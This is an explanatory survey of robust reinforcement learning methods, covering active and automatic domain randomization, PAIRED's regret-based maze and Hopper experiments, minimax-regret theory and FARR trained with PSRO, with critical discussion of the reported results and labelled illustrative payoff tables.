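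Different behaviour is also an imperfect sign that a setting is difficult. A stronger engine changes the spacecraft's next state after the same action, so a discriminator could recognise a strong engine even from a perfect landing. Mehta and colleagues argue that the trajectories become harder to tell apart as the agent improves, and the LunarLander results fit this. The samplers covered the range almost evenly for the first 650,000 of a million steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the agent could handle them, and finally moved to weak ones. But the physics will usually still differ somewhat after the agent has mastered a setting.

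### Tests in simulation and on real robots

Mehta and colleagues compared their method with uniform randomization over the same ranges. They trained five policies per method and ran each from five random starting points. The table gives values as multiples of the default, except for engine strength.

| Task | Parameters | Training range | Hard test settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Engine strength | 8 to 20 | 8 to 11 |
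| Pushing a puck | Puck's friction and damping | 0.67 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.67 |
| Reaching with an arm | Damping of four joints | 0.3 to 2 | 0.2 |
| | Maximum torque of the same joints | 1 to 4 | 1 |

In LunarLander, active domain randomization nearly matched the agent trained on the hand-picked range, while uniform randomization failed with weak engines. In the pushing task, the puck slides on after the arm hits it when friction and damping are low. Only a quarter of the training settings were like this, but the samplers produced them disproportionately often. The resulting policies did better than those from uniform randomization in all but one of the test regions. In the hardest region, policies trained with uniform randomization lost skills they had learned earlier in training.

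The reaching arm's eight parameters interact, so it is hard to guess which combinations are difficult. In the test settings, the arm can fall into positions from which its motors are too weak to lift it. Active domain randomization again performed better there and varied less between runs.

The researchers then moved the policies for pushing and reaching to real robot arms without further training. They varied the puck's friction on one robot and the motors' torque on the other. With five policies and 25 goals per policy, each method had 125 evaluations in each setting. Active domain randomization performed about as well as uniform randomization or better, and its results varied less. This is evidence that the policies transfer to real robots, but the 125 evaluations come from only five training runs, so they are weaker evidence of how reliably the method produces good policies. The experiments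 also don't show how it compares with RARL.

### When the range includes impossible settings

Mehta and colleagues first varied the engine strength from 6 to 20, but the samplers concentrated on the low end and the agent's policies degenerated. They inspected the simulator and found that landing is almost impossible below about 8 because the spacecraft always hits the ground too fast. They then raised the lower limit to 8 by hand. The samplers still concentrated on weak engines, but much less strongly.

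The failure comes from the samplers' reward. A crash at strength 7 looks very different from a smooth landing at 13, and that difference persists because the agent can never learn to land at 7. Some invented returns show how the same settings would score on regret.

| Engine strength | Policy's return | Best achievable return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −100 | −95 | 5 |
| 9 | 50 | 210 | 160 |
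| 13 (reference) | 230 | 240 | 10 |

A maximin adversary would choose 7, where the return is lowest, and the discriminator's score would also favour 7. Regret is highest at 9, where the agent does badly but could do much better. At 7 even the best policy crashes, so regret is small and training there would help little.

Mehta and colleagues present this outcome as a benefit, because the samplers' choices reveal a badly chosen range before anyone tries the policy on a real robot. Uniform randomization would have run a seventh of its episodes below 8 without exposing the problem. Their argument is fair for a single parameter, where a designer can plot the samplers' choices and see where they cluster. It is weaker for the reaching arm's eight parameters, where whether a task is possible may depend on a combination of values, and no simple change to one range would remove the bad settings.

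*Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, changed the samplers' reward. It uses two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice reaches some state in the reference simulator after $t_A$ steps, and Bob then tries to reach it in a randomized one, taking $t_B$ steps. Alice and the samplers both receive a reward proportional to $\max(0, t_B - t_A)$. When the range of puck friction included physically unstable settings, the samplers avoided them, while uniform randomization did not. The reason is not obvious, since the reward is highest when Bob cannot reach the goal at all. Alice's time comes from the reference simulator, so it does not indicate whether the goal is reachable in Bob's.

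### The case against a zero-sum game

One could reward the sampler more when the learner does worse. *VADRA* (Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani, 2018) does this for image recognition, using a zero-sum game to generate difficult images. Mehta and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding such games, one of which is that they can make training unstable. They cite a study of networks that generate images, but RARL has shown similar instability in control tasks, even on simple linear systems.

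Their other reason is that a trained adversary would overpower a new agent, so it is of little use for training one. To show that their samplers don't have this problem, they trained a new agent from scratch using the samplers and discriminator from a finished LunarLander run. It generalised even better than the first agent, though it learned more slowly at the default engine strength. They did not try this with a RARL adversary, but their prediction is plausible given the early failures that Ma and colleagues saw in zero-sum training.

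### Widening the ranges automatically

Automatic domain randomization, a different method from the same year, is also abbreviated ADR. OpenAI introduced it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). This method changes the parameter ranges themselves. Training starts with a single setting measured from the real robot. The algorithm regularly fixes one parameter at the upper or lower end of its current range and draws the others at random. It widens the range if the policy's average performance in these settings is above a high threshold and narrows it if performance is below a low threshold.

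On LunarLander, this method would start at an engine strength of 13 and lower the limit only while the agent could still land, so it should stop before reaching the impossible settings. But within the ranges it mostly samples uniformly and does not search for the settings where the agent most needs practice.

Akkaya and colleagues tested it on a robot hand that had to turn a block to a series of target orientations or manipulate a Rubik's cube. The table gives the average number of successful moves in ten trials on the real hand. A block trial ended after 50 successful moves. Fully scrambling the cube, which is as hard as solving it, required 43.

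| Randomization | Block | Rubik's cube |
|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Automatic, about the same training time | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Automatic, much longer training at larger scale | 32.0 | 26.8 |

The best policy completed the full cube sequence in two of its ten trials. The manual ranges were at a disadvantage because the researchers had chosen them for an earlier version of the hand and simulator. An older policy trained on those ranges had averaged 18.8 successes with the block, but it averaged only 4.0 on the new hardware. This drop also supports automating the choice of ranges, since manual ranges may need retuning whenever the equipment changes.

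The hand's policies had memory and could adapt during a trial. In simulation, flipping the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds less after some practice than on the first attempt, and erasing the policy's memory slowed it down again. Maximin policies for convex rectangular sets do not rely on this kind of learning.

Later work confirms that the order of training matters. *HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that four-legged robots trained on very wide parameter ranges from the start fell over too soon to learn anything useful. Its method widens one group of parameters at a time and returns to an earlier version of the policy if training breaks down. In tests with all seven groups at extreme values, a policy trained by widening all seven succeeded 28.1% of the time, while one trained on only four (motors, mass, outside disturbances and centre of mass) succeeded 36.8% of the time. Adding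 more kinds of variation can therefore make a policy less robust.

### Recent work on learned randomization

Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, give the sampler almost the opposite incentive from an adversary's. Their method, GoFlow, chooses a distribution $p$ over settings to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\left[V(\pi,\theta)\right]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(p)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p)$$

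The first term rewards settings where the policy does well, which steers the sampler away from impossible ones. The entropy term $\mathcal{H}(p)$ rewards covering as many settings as possible, and the last term discourages sudden changes in $p$. A neural network represents $p$, so the distribution can have an irregular shape, for instance when the highest manageable mass depends on the friction. Curtis and colleagues note that adversarial samplers, including active domain randomization by their classification, typically assume that every setting is solvable. GoFlow avoids that assumption, but it may neglect difficult but solvable settings if the entropy term is too weak.

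On a simulated four-legged robot, GoFlow's policies reached the required score in 27.5% of all settings, compared with 7.0% for automatic domain randomization and 1.2% for uniform randomization. The researchers deliberately chose very wide ranges of settings, which suits their method. On a real robot inserting a gear, GoFlow succeeded in nine of ten trials, uniform randomization in six and automatic domain randomization in five. With so few trials, GoFlow's lead over uniform randomization could easily be due to chance. The comparison did not include active domain randomization, so it doesn't show whether GoFlow improves on it.

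Theory gives some support to training for average performance when the designer has enough data. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies an engineer who estimates a linear system from $N$ experiments and then designs a controller. It compares randomizing uniformly over a confidence region with minimizing the largest regret over that region, which it calls robust control. Under both methods, the controller's regret in the true system shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Randomization achieves the best possible rate up to a constant factor. The paper's bound for minimax regret is never smaller than its bound for randomization, and can be much larger when there are many unknown parameters.

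Minimax regret works better when data are scarce. In one example, a system multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, but the engineer's estimate is 1.01. The best controller for the estimate subtracts 0.0424 times the state, so the true state still grows by about 0.8% per step and the cost is infinite. Minimax regret rules out any controller that fails to stabilise some system in the region. In simulations with 500 random seeds, domain randomization also stabilised the system with fewer experiments than a controller designed for the estimate, and it later improved faster than minimax regret. The proof assumes the sampling distribution stays fixed while the controller is optimised, so it does not extend to samplers that change during training.

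## Generating environments that maximise regret with PAIRED

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates regret by training a second agent on the same levels, so it does not need the complete model that exact regret planners use. Dennis and colleagues tested it on mazes and on a simulated hopping robot, where they compared it with a maximin adversary that disturbs the robot's joints.

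### Two agents and a level builder

PAIRED trains three neural networks: the protagonist, an adversary that builds levels for it, and an antagonist. The antagonist plays the same levels as the protagonist but sides with the adversary, since both gain when the antagonist outscores the protagonist. Each agent plays several episodes in a level $\theta$, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return:

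$$\widehat{\mathrm{Regret}}(\theta)=\max_{i}\,U(\tau^A_i)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}U(\tau^P_j)$$

Here $U(\tau)$ is the return of an episode $\tau$, the superscripts stand for antagonist and protagonist, and $M$ is the number of protagonist episodes.

The antagonist's best episode gives a closer estimate of the best achievable return than its average does. Suppose each agent solves a level half the time, success is worth 1 and failure 0, and each plays four episodes. The antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 15/16, so the regret estimate averages $0.94-0.5=0.44$. The true regret is 0.5, because some policy could solve the level every time. Comparing the two agents' averages would give an expected estimate of 0.

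In a maze, the same moves always have the same result, so some policy could always match the antagonist's best episode. The regret estimate is therefore never too high on average, though it can be too low. In a random environment, one lucky episode can make the estimate too high.

A round of training in the maze task has four steps:

1. The adversary starts with an empty 15 by 15 grid. The outer squares are walls, which leaves 169 free squares. It places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then walls for 50 steps. Before each placement it observes the grid so far, the step number and 50 random numbers, which allow it to build a different maze each time. Placing a wall on an occupied square has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls.
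2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the finished maze. They observe a 5 by 5 patch of the grid and the direction they are facing, and have memory.
3. The algorithm calculates the estimated regret.
4. It updates all three networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The adversary and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

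Neither agent can affect the other's return, so the antagonist raises the regret by raising its own return, and the protagonist lowers the regret by raising its own. Both could therefore train on the maze's ordinary rewards instead of the regret, which only the adversary needs. The choice made some difference in practice, because subtracting another agent's fluctuating return adds noise. Agents trained on ordinary rewards learned to solve longer mazes, but Dennis and colleagues trained the agents on regret in the settings they selected for their transfer tests.

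### From easy levels to hard ones

An agent that reaches the goal at step $m$ of an episode with at most $T$ steps receives a reward of $1-0.9m/T$, and an agent that never reaches it receives 0. In a maze with no path to the goal, both agents receive 0, so the PAIRED adversary's reward is also 0. A maximin adversary's reward, by contrast, is the negative of the protagonist's return, so an unsolvable maze guarantees it the highest possible reward.

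The reward for speed also affects which solvable mazes the adversary prefers. Jaques and Dennis (2021) explain this in *PAIRED* by imagining a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that fails in every maze. The regret then equals the antagonist's return, which is higher when the goal is quicker to reach. The table applies the reward formula to three invented mazes with a limit of 250 steps. In the last two columns, the protagonist has learned to solve the short maze in 15 steps.

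| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return at first | Regret at first | Protagonist's return later | Regret later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal 10 steps away | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Goal 40 steps away | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 |

The adversary first chooses the short maze, which is the easiest one that the protagonist fails. Once the protagonist can solve it, the longer maze has the most regret. The levels therefore become harder as the protagonist improves, without the designer specifying an order. If success were worth 1 however long it took, both solvable mazes would start with a regret of 1, and maximising regret would not favour the shorter one.

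In practice, the antagonist starts training with performance as poor as the protagonist's. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that both agents may therefore fail a level that is hard but possible, so its estimated regret is 0, the same as for an impossible level. This may help at first by keeping the adversary away from levels that are far too hard, but it can also leave an entire type of level out of training.

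*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports such a case in mazes where the agent may need a key. The antagonist had trained on the same levels as the protagonist, so it was probably no better at using the key. The adversary therefore received little reward for building levels that required a key, and the protagonist did extremely badly on hand-designed levels that required one.

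The way the adversary builds a level can cause the same problem. Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that filled the grid square by square, placing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing in each. It could build a greater variety of mazes, but the agents learned to solve only paths of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version described above. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Both agents then fail, and the adversary has no differences in regret to learn from.

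PAIRED can also fail when the antagonist learns and the protagonist does not. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the adversary has an incentive to help the antagonist succeed, although its job is to set both agents a fair test. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an example from a car-racing task where the adversary designs the track. Early in training, the adversary found tracks that exploited the protagonist's weaknesses, and the protagonist never recovered. After two million steps, the tracks became much simpler because the antagonist drove well on them and the protagonist still did not. After five million steps, the protagonist could not drive round simple circular tracks.

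Those tracks met the table's criteria for ideal training levels, since they were easy and the protagonist failed on them. However, the protagonist may not find a better policy by practising on a high-regret level, even though high regret shows that one exists.

### When minimax regret guarantees success

Domain randomization, maximin training and PAIRED each correspond to a decision rule, and Dennis and colleagues show that this correspondence extends to many other rules. If a generator can give each policy its own distribution of levels, ranking the policies by their average returns can produce almost any order. The main requirement is that a policy must rank above another if its worst return is higher than the other's best.

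Their argument for choosing minimax regret is a theorem about tasks where success and failure are clearly different. It has three conditions:

- Every achievable return is either a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, and every success is worth more than every failure.
- Returns of the same kind differ by less than the gap between success and failure, so $S_{\max}-S_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}-F_{\min}$ are both smaller than $S_{\min}-F_{\max}$.
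- Some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, every minimax-regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible.

The proof compares regrets with the gap $C=S_{\min}-F_{\max}$. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that satisfies the third condition. In a solvable level, $\pi^*$ and the best policy both succeed, so the regret of $\pi^*$ is at most $S_{\max}-S_{\min}$. In an unsolvable level, both fail, so its regret is at most $F_{\max}-F_{\min}$. Both amounts are smaller than $C$, so the largest regret of $\pi^*$ is too. The largest regret of a minimax-regret policy cannot exceed that of $\pi^*$, so it is also smaller than $C$. But a policy that fails in a solvable level earns at most $F_{\max}$ when it could have earned at least $S_{\min}$, so its regret is at least $C$. Therefore, a minimax-regret policy cannot fail in a solvable level.

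The two payoff tables of Dennis and colleagues showed that neither maximin nor choosing the highest average payoff has this property. In those tables, the gap is 75 and the spreads are 25 and 1, so the condition on the returns holds by a wide margin.

The reward in the PAIRED maze experiment does not meet the condition that successes differ from each other by less than the smallest gap between a success and a failure. A success earns between 0.1 and almost 1, and a failure earns 0. The smallest gap is therefore 0.1, but successes can differ by nearly 0.9.

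This can change which policy minimax regret selects. Suppose a slow policy solves every maze but earns only 0.4 in an easy maze where 0.95 is possible. A fast policy is nearly perfect in easy mazes but fails in a long one where the best possible return is 0.5. The largest regret is 0.55 for the slow policy and 0.5 for the fast one, so minimax regret selects the fast policy, which sometimes fails. If speed affected less than half of the reward for success, the condition would hold. A small bonus for speed would therefore keep the guarantee and still favour easy levels first.

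The third condition also fails in some simple tasks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of T-shaped mazes where the goal is to the left of the junction in one and to the right in the other. The agent cannot see which maze it is in. Finding the goal is worth 1 and failing is worth −1. No policy always succeeds in both mazes, and the minimax-regret policy is to turn at random, which has an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each.

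Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where success is worth 0.9 and failure 0, so regret is at most 0.9. A policy that turns at random in the T-mazes and fails in every ordinary maze therefore still minimises the largest regret, even though another policy could do equally well in the T-mazes and also solve the ordinary ones. The agent can stop improving at such a policy, because the adversary keeps choosing the T-mazes even when the agent has nothing more to learn from them.

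The theorem also does not cover policies that succeed only some of the time, since their expected return can fall between the returns for success and failure. A mixture of risky policies can then have less regret than a policy that always succeeds, as in the second payoff table.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

The theorem above concerns the minimax-regret rule and does not show whether PAIRED's training finds a policy that follows it. Dennis and colleagues connect the two by proving that the protagonist's policy minimises the largest regret if the three players are at a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and adversary are jointly playing a best response to the protagonist. The second condition means that the antagonist and adversary could not increase the regret even by changing the antagonist's policy and the level together.

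The proof treats the antagonist and the adversary as a single player, which makes the game two-player and zero-sum. The combined player can choose any level together with the best policy for it, so the most it can win against a given protagonist is that protagonist's largest regret. In an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, each player uses a strategy with the best worst case, so the protagonist uses a policy that minimises its largest regret.

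The antagonist and the adversary may fail to coordinate at an ordinary equilibrium. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist can both cross open rooms perfectly but cannot follow corridors, and the adversary builds only rooms. The estimated regret, which is the difference between the two agents' returns, is then 0. It stays at 0 if the adversary alone switches to corridors, because both agents fail there. The antagonist also gains nothing by learning to follow corridors alone, because the adversary builds none. No player can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though the protagonist's true regret in corridors is high. Something similar seems to have happened in the mazes with keys.

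Without assuming coordination, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist's policy, so the regret in equilibrium cannot be above 0. If the antagonist did better than the protagonist in some other level, the adversary would switch to that level. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) write in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* that PAIRED then minimises regret only with respect to the antagonist's policy. In the corridor example, this weaker guarantee holds but is of little use, because the antagonist fails there too.

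Conference reviewers of Dennis and colleagues' paper raised both problems. One objected that there was little reason to expect the antagonist to outperform the protagonist, so the regret estimates would be systematically wrong. Another asked how often the antagonist and adversary actually coordinate.

The published paper includes two variants meant to strengthen the antagonist. In one, whichever of two agents is doing better serves as the antagonist. The other trains populations of agents and adversaries, and estimates regret as the best agent's return minus the population's average. Both variants produced shorter solved paths and transferred worse than standard PAIRED, though they still solved some difficult mazes that domain randomization and maximin training could not. Dennis and colleagues suggest the variants did worse because an antagonist that keeps changing cannot coordinate with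 the adversary. This fits the theory, but the experiments did not measure coordination, and the variants also changed how noisy the regret estimates were.

Jaques and Dennis report that an improved version of PAIRED, which uses a flexible antagonist and an adversary that builds web pages, reached a 75% success rate on standard web-navigation tasks. That was four times the rate of the strongest curriculum-learning baseline.

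Neither equilibrium result shows that training will reach an equilibrium, and Mediratta and colleagues list several reasons why it may not. The two agents keep changing, so the same maze can earn the adversary different rewards at different times. The adversary also has to learn which placements mattered from a single reward, received after it has placed everything in the maze.

### Transfer to harder mazes

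Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with two main baselines, training five policies per method from different random seeds. Domain randomization placed the agent, the goal and the walls uniformly at random. The maximin baseline used the same kind of adversary as PAIRED but no antagonist, and rewarded the adversary for lowering the protagonist's return.

PAIRED's mazes began with few walls and short paths, then gained more walls and longer paths during training. Its protagonist learned to solve longer mazes than the baselines did. Another baseline, which used populations of agents and maximin adversaries, did about as well as domain randomization, so variety among the adversaries did not make up for the maximin objective.

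In the transfer tests, each policy attempted each of several hand-designed environments ten times. All the methods did well in the two easiest tests, which changed only the number of walls, although maximin training did significantly worse with 50 walls. PAIRED had a large advantage in a grid divided into 16 rooms. The two hardest tests, Labyrinth and Maze, required long paths around continuous walls.

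| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Maximin adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

This is probably because random walls rarely form corridors. PAIRED's adversary built structures that looked much like parts of a maze within the agent's small field of view, so the protagonist could practise following walls without seeing the test layouts.

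The evidence is limited because each percentage summarises only 50 attempts, ten by each of five policies. The 18% in Maze is nine successes, which could all have come from a single policy that nearly always solved it. PAIRED's 20 successes in Labyrinth must have come from at least two policies.

The tuning may also have favoured PAIRED slightly. Dennis and colleagues searched the same shared settings for PAIRED and the maximin baseline, but PAIRED had two extra options, training the agents on regret and replacing negative regrets with 0. They chose the final settings on validation levels that included a different labyrinth and a different maze. The policies had not seen the test layouts, but the settings had been chosen partly for how well they worked on similar ones.

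Later reruns of PAIRED were less favourable. Mediratta and colleagues, who include some of PAIRED's inventors, trained it on mazes with 25 walls, and it solved 27% of attempts at Labyrinth and none at Maze. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* found PAIRED very similar to domain randomization in standard mazes.

Differences in training may account for part of the gap. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, notes that the original results came after three billion training steps, while Mediratta and colleagues used 250 million. Their standard version also lacked an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping a network's choices varied, which the adversary had in the original transfer experiment. Without it, the adversary settled on a narrow range of levels, and in a related experiment its mazes became emptier as training went on, the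 reverse of the original trend. Adding a bonus for all three networks raised the average success rate over 12 test mazes from 24% to 45%. PAIRED can produce useful mazes, but this depends on long training or careful settings, and the theory does not show that dependence.

### Comparison with a force adversary on Hopper

Dennis and colleagues also tested PAIRED on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that Pinto and colleagues had used for RARL. Here $\theta$ is a sequence of extra torques, one for each joint at each time step. In PAIRED, the protagonist and the antagonist receive the same torques, so the difference between their returns still estimates regret. The maximin baseline has no antagonist, and its adversary tries to minimise the robot's return.

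The agents first trained for 100 iterations without an adversary. The adversary's maximum torque then rose from 0.1 to 1.0 times the robot's strength over 300 iterations, and training continued at full strength. With this much torque, the maximin adversary could make hopping impossible, and it drove the agent's return to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary also lowered the protagonist's return, but it kept the task possible, since it gets no reward when the antagonist also fails.

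The researchers then tested the policies with altered mass and friction. PAIRED's policy earned a higher return across the range of conditions, while the maximin policy did badly. Huang and colleagues later found a similar contrast in their highway-merging task.

The comparison tests the two objectives under the same adversary. It is less informative about RARL, which gives its adversary different abilities.

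| | RARL on Hopper | Maximin baseline for PAIRED |
|---|---|---|
| Where the adversary acts | Foot | Every joint |
| What the adversary observes | The robot's state | Only the time step |
| Maximum disturbance | Fixed cap | Rises to the robot's full strength |
| Learning algorithm | TRPO | PPO |
| Protagonist's network | Two layers of 64 units | Two layers of 32 units |

An adversary that observes only the time step cannot react when the robot stumbles, so its torques follow a schedule, apart from any randomness in its policy. This restriction suits PAIRED, because an adversary that responded to the robot's state would disturb the two agents differently once their movements diverged. The restriction applied to both methods, so it did not obviously favour PAIRED, but it meant that neither protagonist trained against the reactive pushes used in RARL.

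The adversary's strength matters more. This baseline raised the limit on that strength until it no longer protected the agent as RARL's cap does. If the limit rose steadily, it passed a quarter of the robot's strength after 50 of the 300 iterations. Vinitsky and colleagues capped their adversaries at that level, and a maximin agent trained with the limit held there might have been much more robust.

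The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim, which Dennis and colleagues also make, that the limits on a regret-based adversary need not be chosen as carefully. This is useful when nobody knows what limit is safe, but the experiment does not show that regret works better than a well-tuned maximin adversary. Other methods can also keep the task possible, such as the initially random adversary that Reddi and colleagues use in QARL.

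Dennis and colleagues also tuned each method separately, trying three learning rates and two values of lambda, which controls how far ahead PPO relies on observed rewards when it judges an action. The best learning rate was 0.005 for PAIRED and 0.0005 for the maximin baseline. Separate tuning is reasonable, since one setting rarely suits two methods, and both had the same six combinations available. But the final policies were trained with different learning rates as well as different objectives, so some of PAIRED's advantage could come from a learning rate that happened to suit the test. The paper also gives PAIRED's lambda as 0.09, probably a misprint for 0.9 because the values it lists are 0.5 and 0.9, which makes an exact rerun harder.

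The experiment also had no domain randomization baseline. On the Hopper tests of Vinitsky and colleagues, domain randomization had much better worst-case performance than training against adversaries, so PAIRED's result is harder to judge without it. However, PAIRED never needs to train on different masses or frictions, which is useful if the designer does not know which properties will change.

In the closest later test, *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) used a different force adversary, which chose the distribution of horizontal pushes on Hopper's torso, including pushes too strong for any policy to withstand. The agent again failed to learn under maximin training. It learned under regret training, but its worst-case return was good only when the test left out the harder of the possible conditions.

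## Comparing worst-case, average and regret training when some environments are impossible

The Hopper result of Lanier and colleagues comes from a wider experiment on tasks where some settings make success impossible. They compared maximin, average return (domain randomization), minimax regret and their own proposal, feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR), which applies maximin only to environments where the agent could do reasonably well. They kept the training procedure nearly the same for all four objectives. Comparing PAIRED with RARL directly would provide little evidence about either objective, because their training procedures differ as well.

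### Defining a feasible environment

If the uncertainty set is too wide, a maximin adversary can make the task impossible. When the adversary controls only the force on a pole balanced on a cart, the designer can lower the limit on that force by hand until training works. Setting limits by hand is much harder in a simulated warehouse, where an adversary might put an item out of reach or block a corridor permanently.

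FARR replaces these limits with a single number, $\lambda$. An environment parameter is feasible if some policy can reach an expected return of at least $\lambda$ there:

$$\mathcal{F}^\lambda=\left\{\theta\in\Theta:\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)\ge\lambda\right\}$$

The objective is then maximin over the feasible set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}^\lambda}\ V(\pi,\theta)$$

Lanier and colleagues give two situations in which ignoring the other environments makes sense. The designer may know that a return of at least $\lambda$ is achievable in the real environment, or may not care how the agent behaves where that return is unachievable. For example, it may not matter where a warehouse robot goes if no path leads to its shelf.

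Nobody knows at the start of training which parameters are feasible, so FARR lets the adversary pick any $\theta$ and penalises it for infeasible ones. The game's payoff to the protagonist becomes

$$V^\lambda(\pi,\theta)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)<\lambda\\[2pt] V(\pi,\theta) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the adversary receives the negative of this. If $C$ is larger than any return the protagonist could earn, an infeasible $\theta$ always costs the adversary more than a feasible one. The adversary therefore never uses infeasible parameters at a Nash equilibrium, so every equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the game with only feasible parameters. The proof requires only that at least one parameter is feasible.

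### A bowl in a locked cabinet

Lanier and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that has to fetch a bowl. The adversary puts the bowl in the left cabinet (easy to open), the middle one (difficult to open) or the right one (locked). The robot cannot see where the bowl is and must decide whether to try to fetch it. A failed attempt is penalized. The threshold $\lambda$ is 1 and $C$ is 500. The payoffs below are invented to fit this description.

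| | Left | Middle | Right (locked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of trying | 10 | 2 | −5 |
| Value of not trying | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of trying | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Regret of not trying | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| FARR payoff of trying | 10 | 2 | 500 |
| FARR payoff of not trying | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Under maximin, the robot never tries, because trying with any positive probability would lower its worst-case value below 0. Under FARR, the adversary avoids the locked cabinet and chooses the middle one, so the robot always tries and is guaranteed at least 2.

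Minimax regret falls in between. If the robot tries with probability $q$, its regret is $10(1-q)$ for the left cabinet and $5q$ for the right. The largest regret is minimized at $q=2/3$, where both equal 3.33. This policy has a value of only 1.33 in the middle cabinet. At equilibrium, the adversary chooses the left cabinet a third of the time and the right cabinet otherwise. It never chooses the middle one, the hardest feasible case, because the robot has little to gain there.

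Trying averages 2.33 over the three cabinets, so domain randomization makes the same choice as FARR. But if the penalty for a failed attempt were 20 instead of 5, the average would be −2.67, and a robot trained with domain randomization would not try. One trained with minimax regret would try only a third of the time. A robot trained with FARR would still try, which is an advantage only if the bowl is never behind the lock in real use.

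### Finding an equilibrium for each objective

To compare the objectives, Lanier and colleagues needed a procedure that would come close to an equilibrium for each one. They used policy space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. PSRO keeps every policy it has trained and builds a payoff table from them. The version for FARR works as follows:

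1. It starts with a few protagonist policies and a few values of $\theta$, and estimates the payoff for each pair by simulation.
2. It computes an equilibrium of the small game in which the players can use only these options. The result is a mixture for each player, and this step takes about a second.
3. It trains a new protagonist policy against the adversary's current mixture, using ordinary reinforcement learning.
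4. It adds three random values of $\theta$. For each, it trains a separate evaluator policy on that $\theta$ alone to estimate the best achievable return.
5. It fills in the missing payoffs and returns to step 2.

At the end, the protagonist draws one policy from its mixture at the start of each episode.

Keeping old policies stops the robot in the wind from switching endlessly between leaning north and leaning south. Once the table contains both ways of leaning and both winds, each wind blows half the time at the table's equilibrium, so PSRO next trains the careful walk. Adding the careful walk to the table ends the cycle, because neither player can then do better. Training only against the latest opponent is a special case of PSRO that gives all the weight to the newest policy.

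A theorem in *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) supports looking for such mixtures. It covers games with finitely many hidden conditions, actions, observations and time steps, in which an adversary chooses the condition once, before the episode. If both players may use mixtures, the highest value the protagonist can guarantee equals the lowest value to which the adversary can limit it, so it doesn't matter who commits first.

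For maximin, each entry in the PSRO table is the protagonist's return. For regret, the entry is that return minus the evaluator's, and for FARR it is $C$ if the evaluator's return is below $\lambda$. The protagonist's learning algorithm is the same in all three cases. This comparison also tests the regret objective better than PAIRED does, because the evaluator trains on one $\theta$ until its budget runs out and is therefore less likely than PAIRED's antagonist to underestimate the achievable return.

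The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the training procedure. Domain randomization needs no equilibrium, so Lanier and colleagues trained a single policy for it, while the other objectives produced mixtures of policies that can hedge between hidden conditions. PSRO also has no convergence guarantee for tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints, although they found its mixtures hard to exploit in practice.

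### A hidden goal among lava

Lava World is a 5 by 5 grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary places a goal on the platform or in the lava. The agent observes only its own position, not the goal. It loses 1 for each step until it reaches the goal, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. If the agent enters lava, it loses 15 and the episode ends, even if the goal is there. With $\lambda=-10$, the feasible goals are exactly those on the platform.

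Lanier and colleagues scored each method by its return on the worst feasible goal, and FARR scored highest. The maximin adversary learned to put the goal in the lava every time. The agent then learned to jump straight into the lava, because the penalty for that is 15, compared with 20 for an unsuccessful search.

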